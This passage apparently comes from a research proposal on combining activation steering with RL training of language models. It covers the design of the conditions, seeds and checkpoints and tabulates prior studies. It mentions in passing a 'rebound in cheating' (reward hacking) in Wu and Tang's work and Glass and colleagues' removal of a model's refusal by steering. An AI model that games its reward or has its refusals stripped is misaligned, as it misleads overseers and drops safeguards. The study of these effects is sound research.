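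The other arrangements need different comparisons. Rollout-only steering requires checking whether the finished model writes for experts more often than a control model trained with the same reward but no vector. With training-only steering, a lower rate than the control's would mean that the weights had compensated for the vector. Always-on steering requires tests with the vector both on and off.

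Five seeds per condition would be a reasonable start. Glass and colleagues repeated one RLHF run five times from the same steered model, and refusal rates ranged only from 13% to 16%. The rate of a style that the reward ignores may vary more between runs. If its standard deviation were 5 percentage points, the difference between two conditions with five seeds each would have a standard error of about 3 points.

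Saving a checkpoint every ten steps would catch reversals like the rebound in cheating that Wu and Tang found. The behavior rate and projection take little compute, so they can be measured at every checkpoint. The other tests could be run only at the start, middle and end of training.

The whole design has 35 conditions, or 175 runs, with the two control vectors tested in each arrangement under one reward and one reference. A smaller group could begin with arrangement 4 and the unsteered controls, which together take nine conditions, or 45 runs.

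Existing studies fill some of the cells, mostly with different behaviors and methods:

| Arrangement | Reward favors the behavior | Reward ignores it | Reward opposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rollout-only | Zhang and colleagues: VSPO | Zeng and colleagues: ASE, which measured accuracy and no chosen behavior | Wu and Tang: hook against cheating |
| 2. Training-only | – | – | – |
| 3. Always-on | – | – | Possibly Wu and Tang, if the hook stayed on |
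| 4. Written in beforehand | Glass and colleagues: brevity, mildly favored | Zhang and colleagues: style taught by demonstrations | Glass and colleagues: refusal removed, weakly opposed |

The entries for Glass and colleagues depend on what their reward model preferred. It seems to have favored brevity a little, since RLHF made the unsteered models' answers somewhat shorter. It also scored harmful answers low, which weakly opposed the removal of refusal. None of these studies compares a steered KL reference with an unsteered one. ASE had no KL penalty, and both Glass and colleagues and Wu and Tang used a coefficient of 0.001, at which the choice of reference would probably have made little difference.
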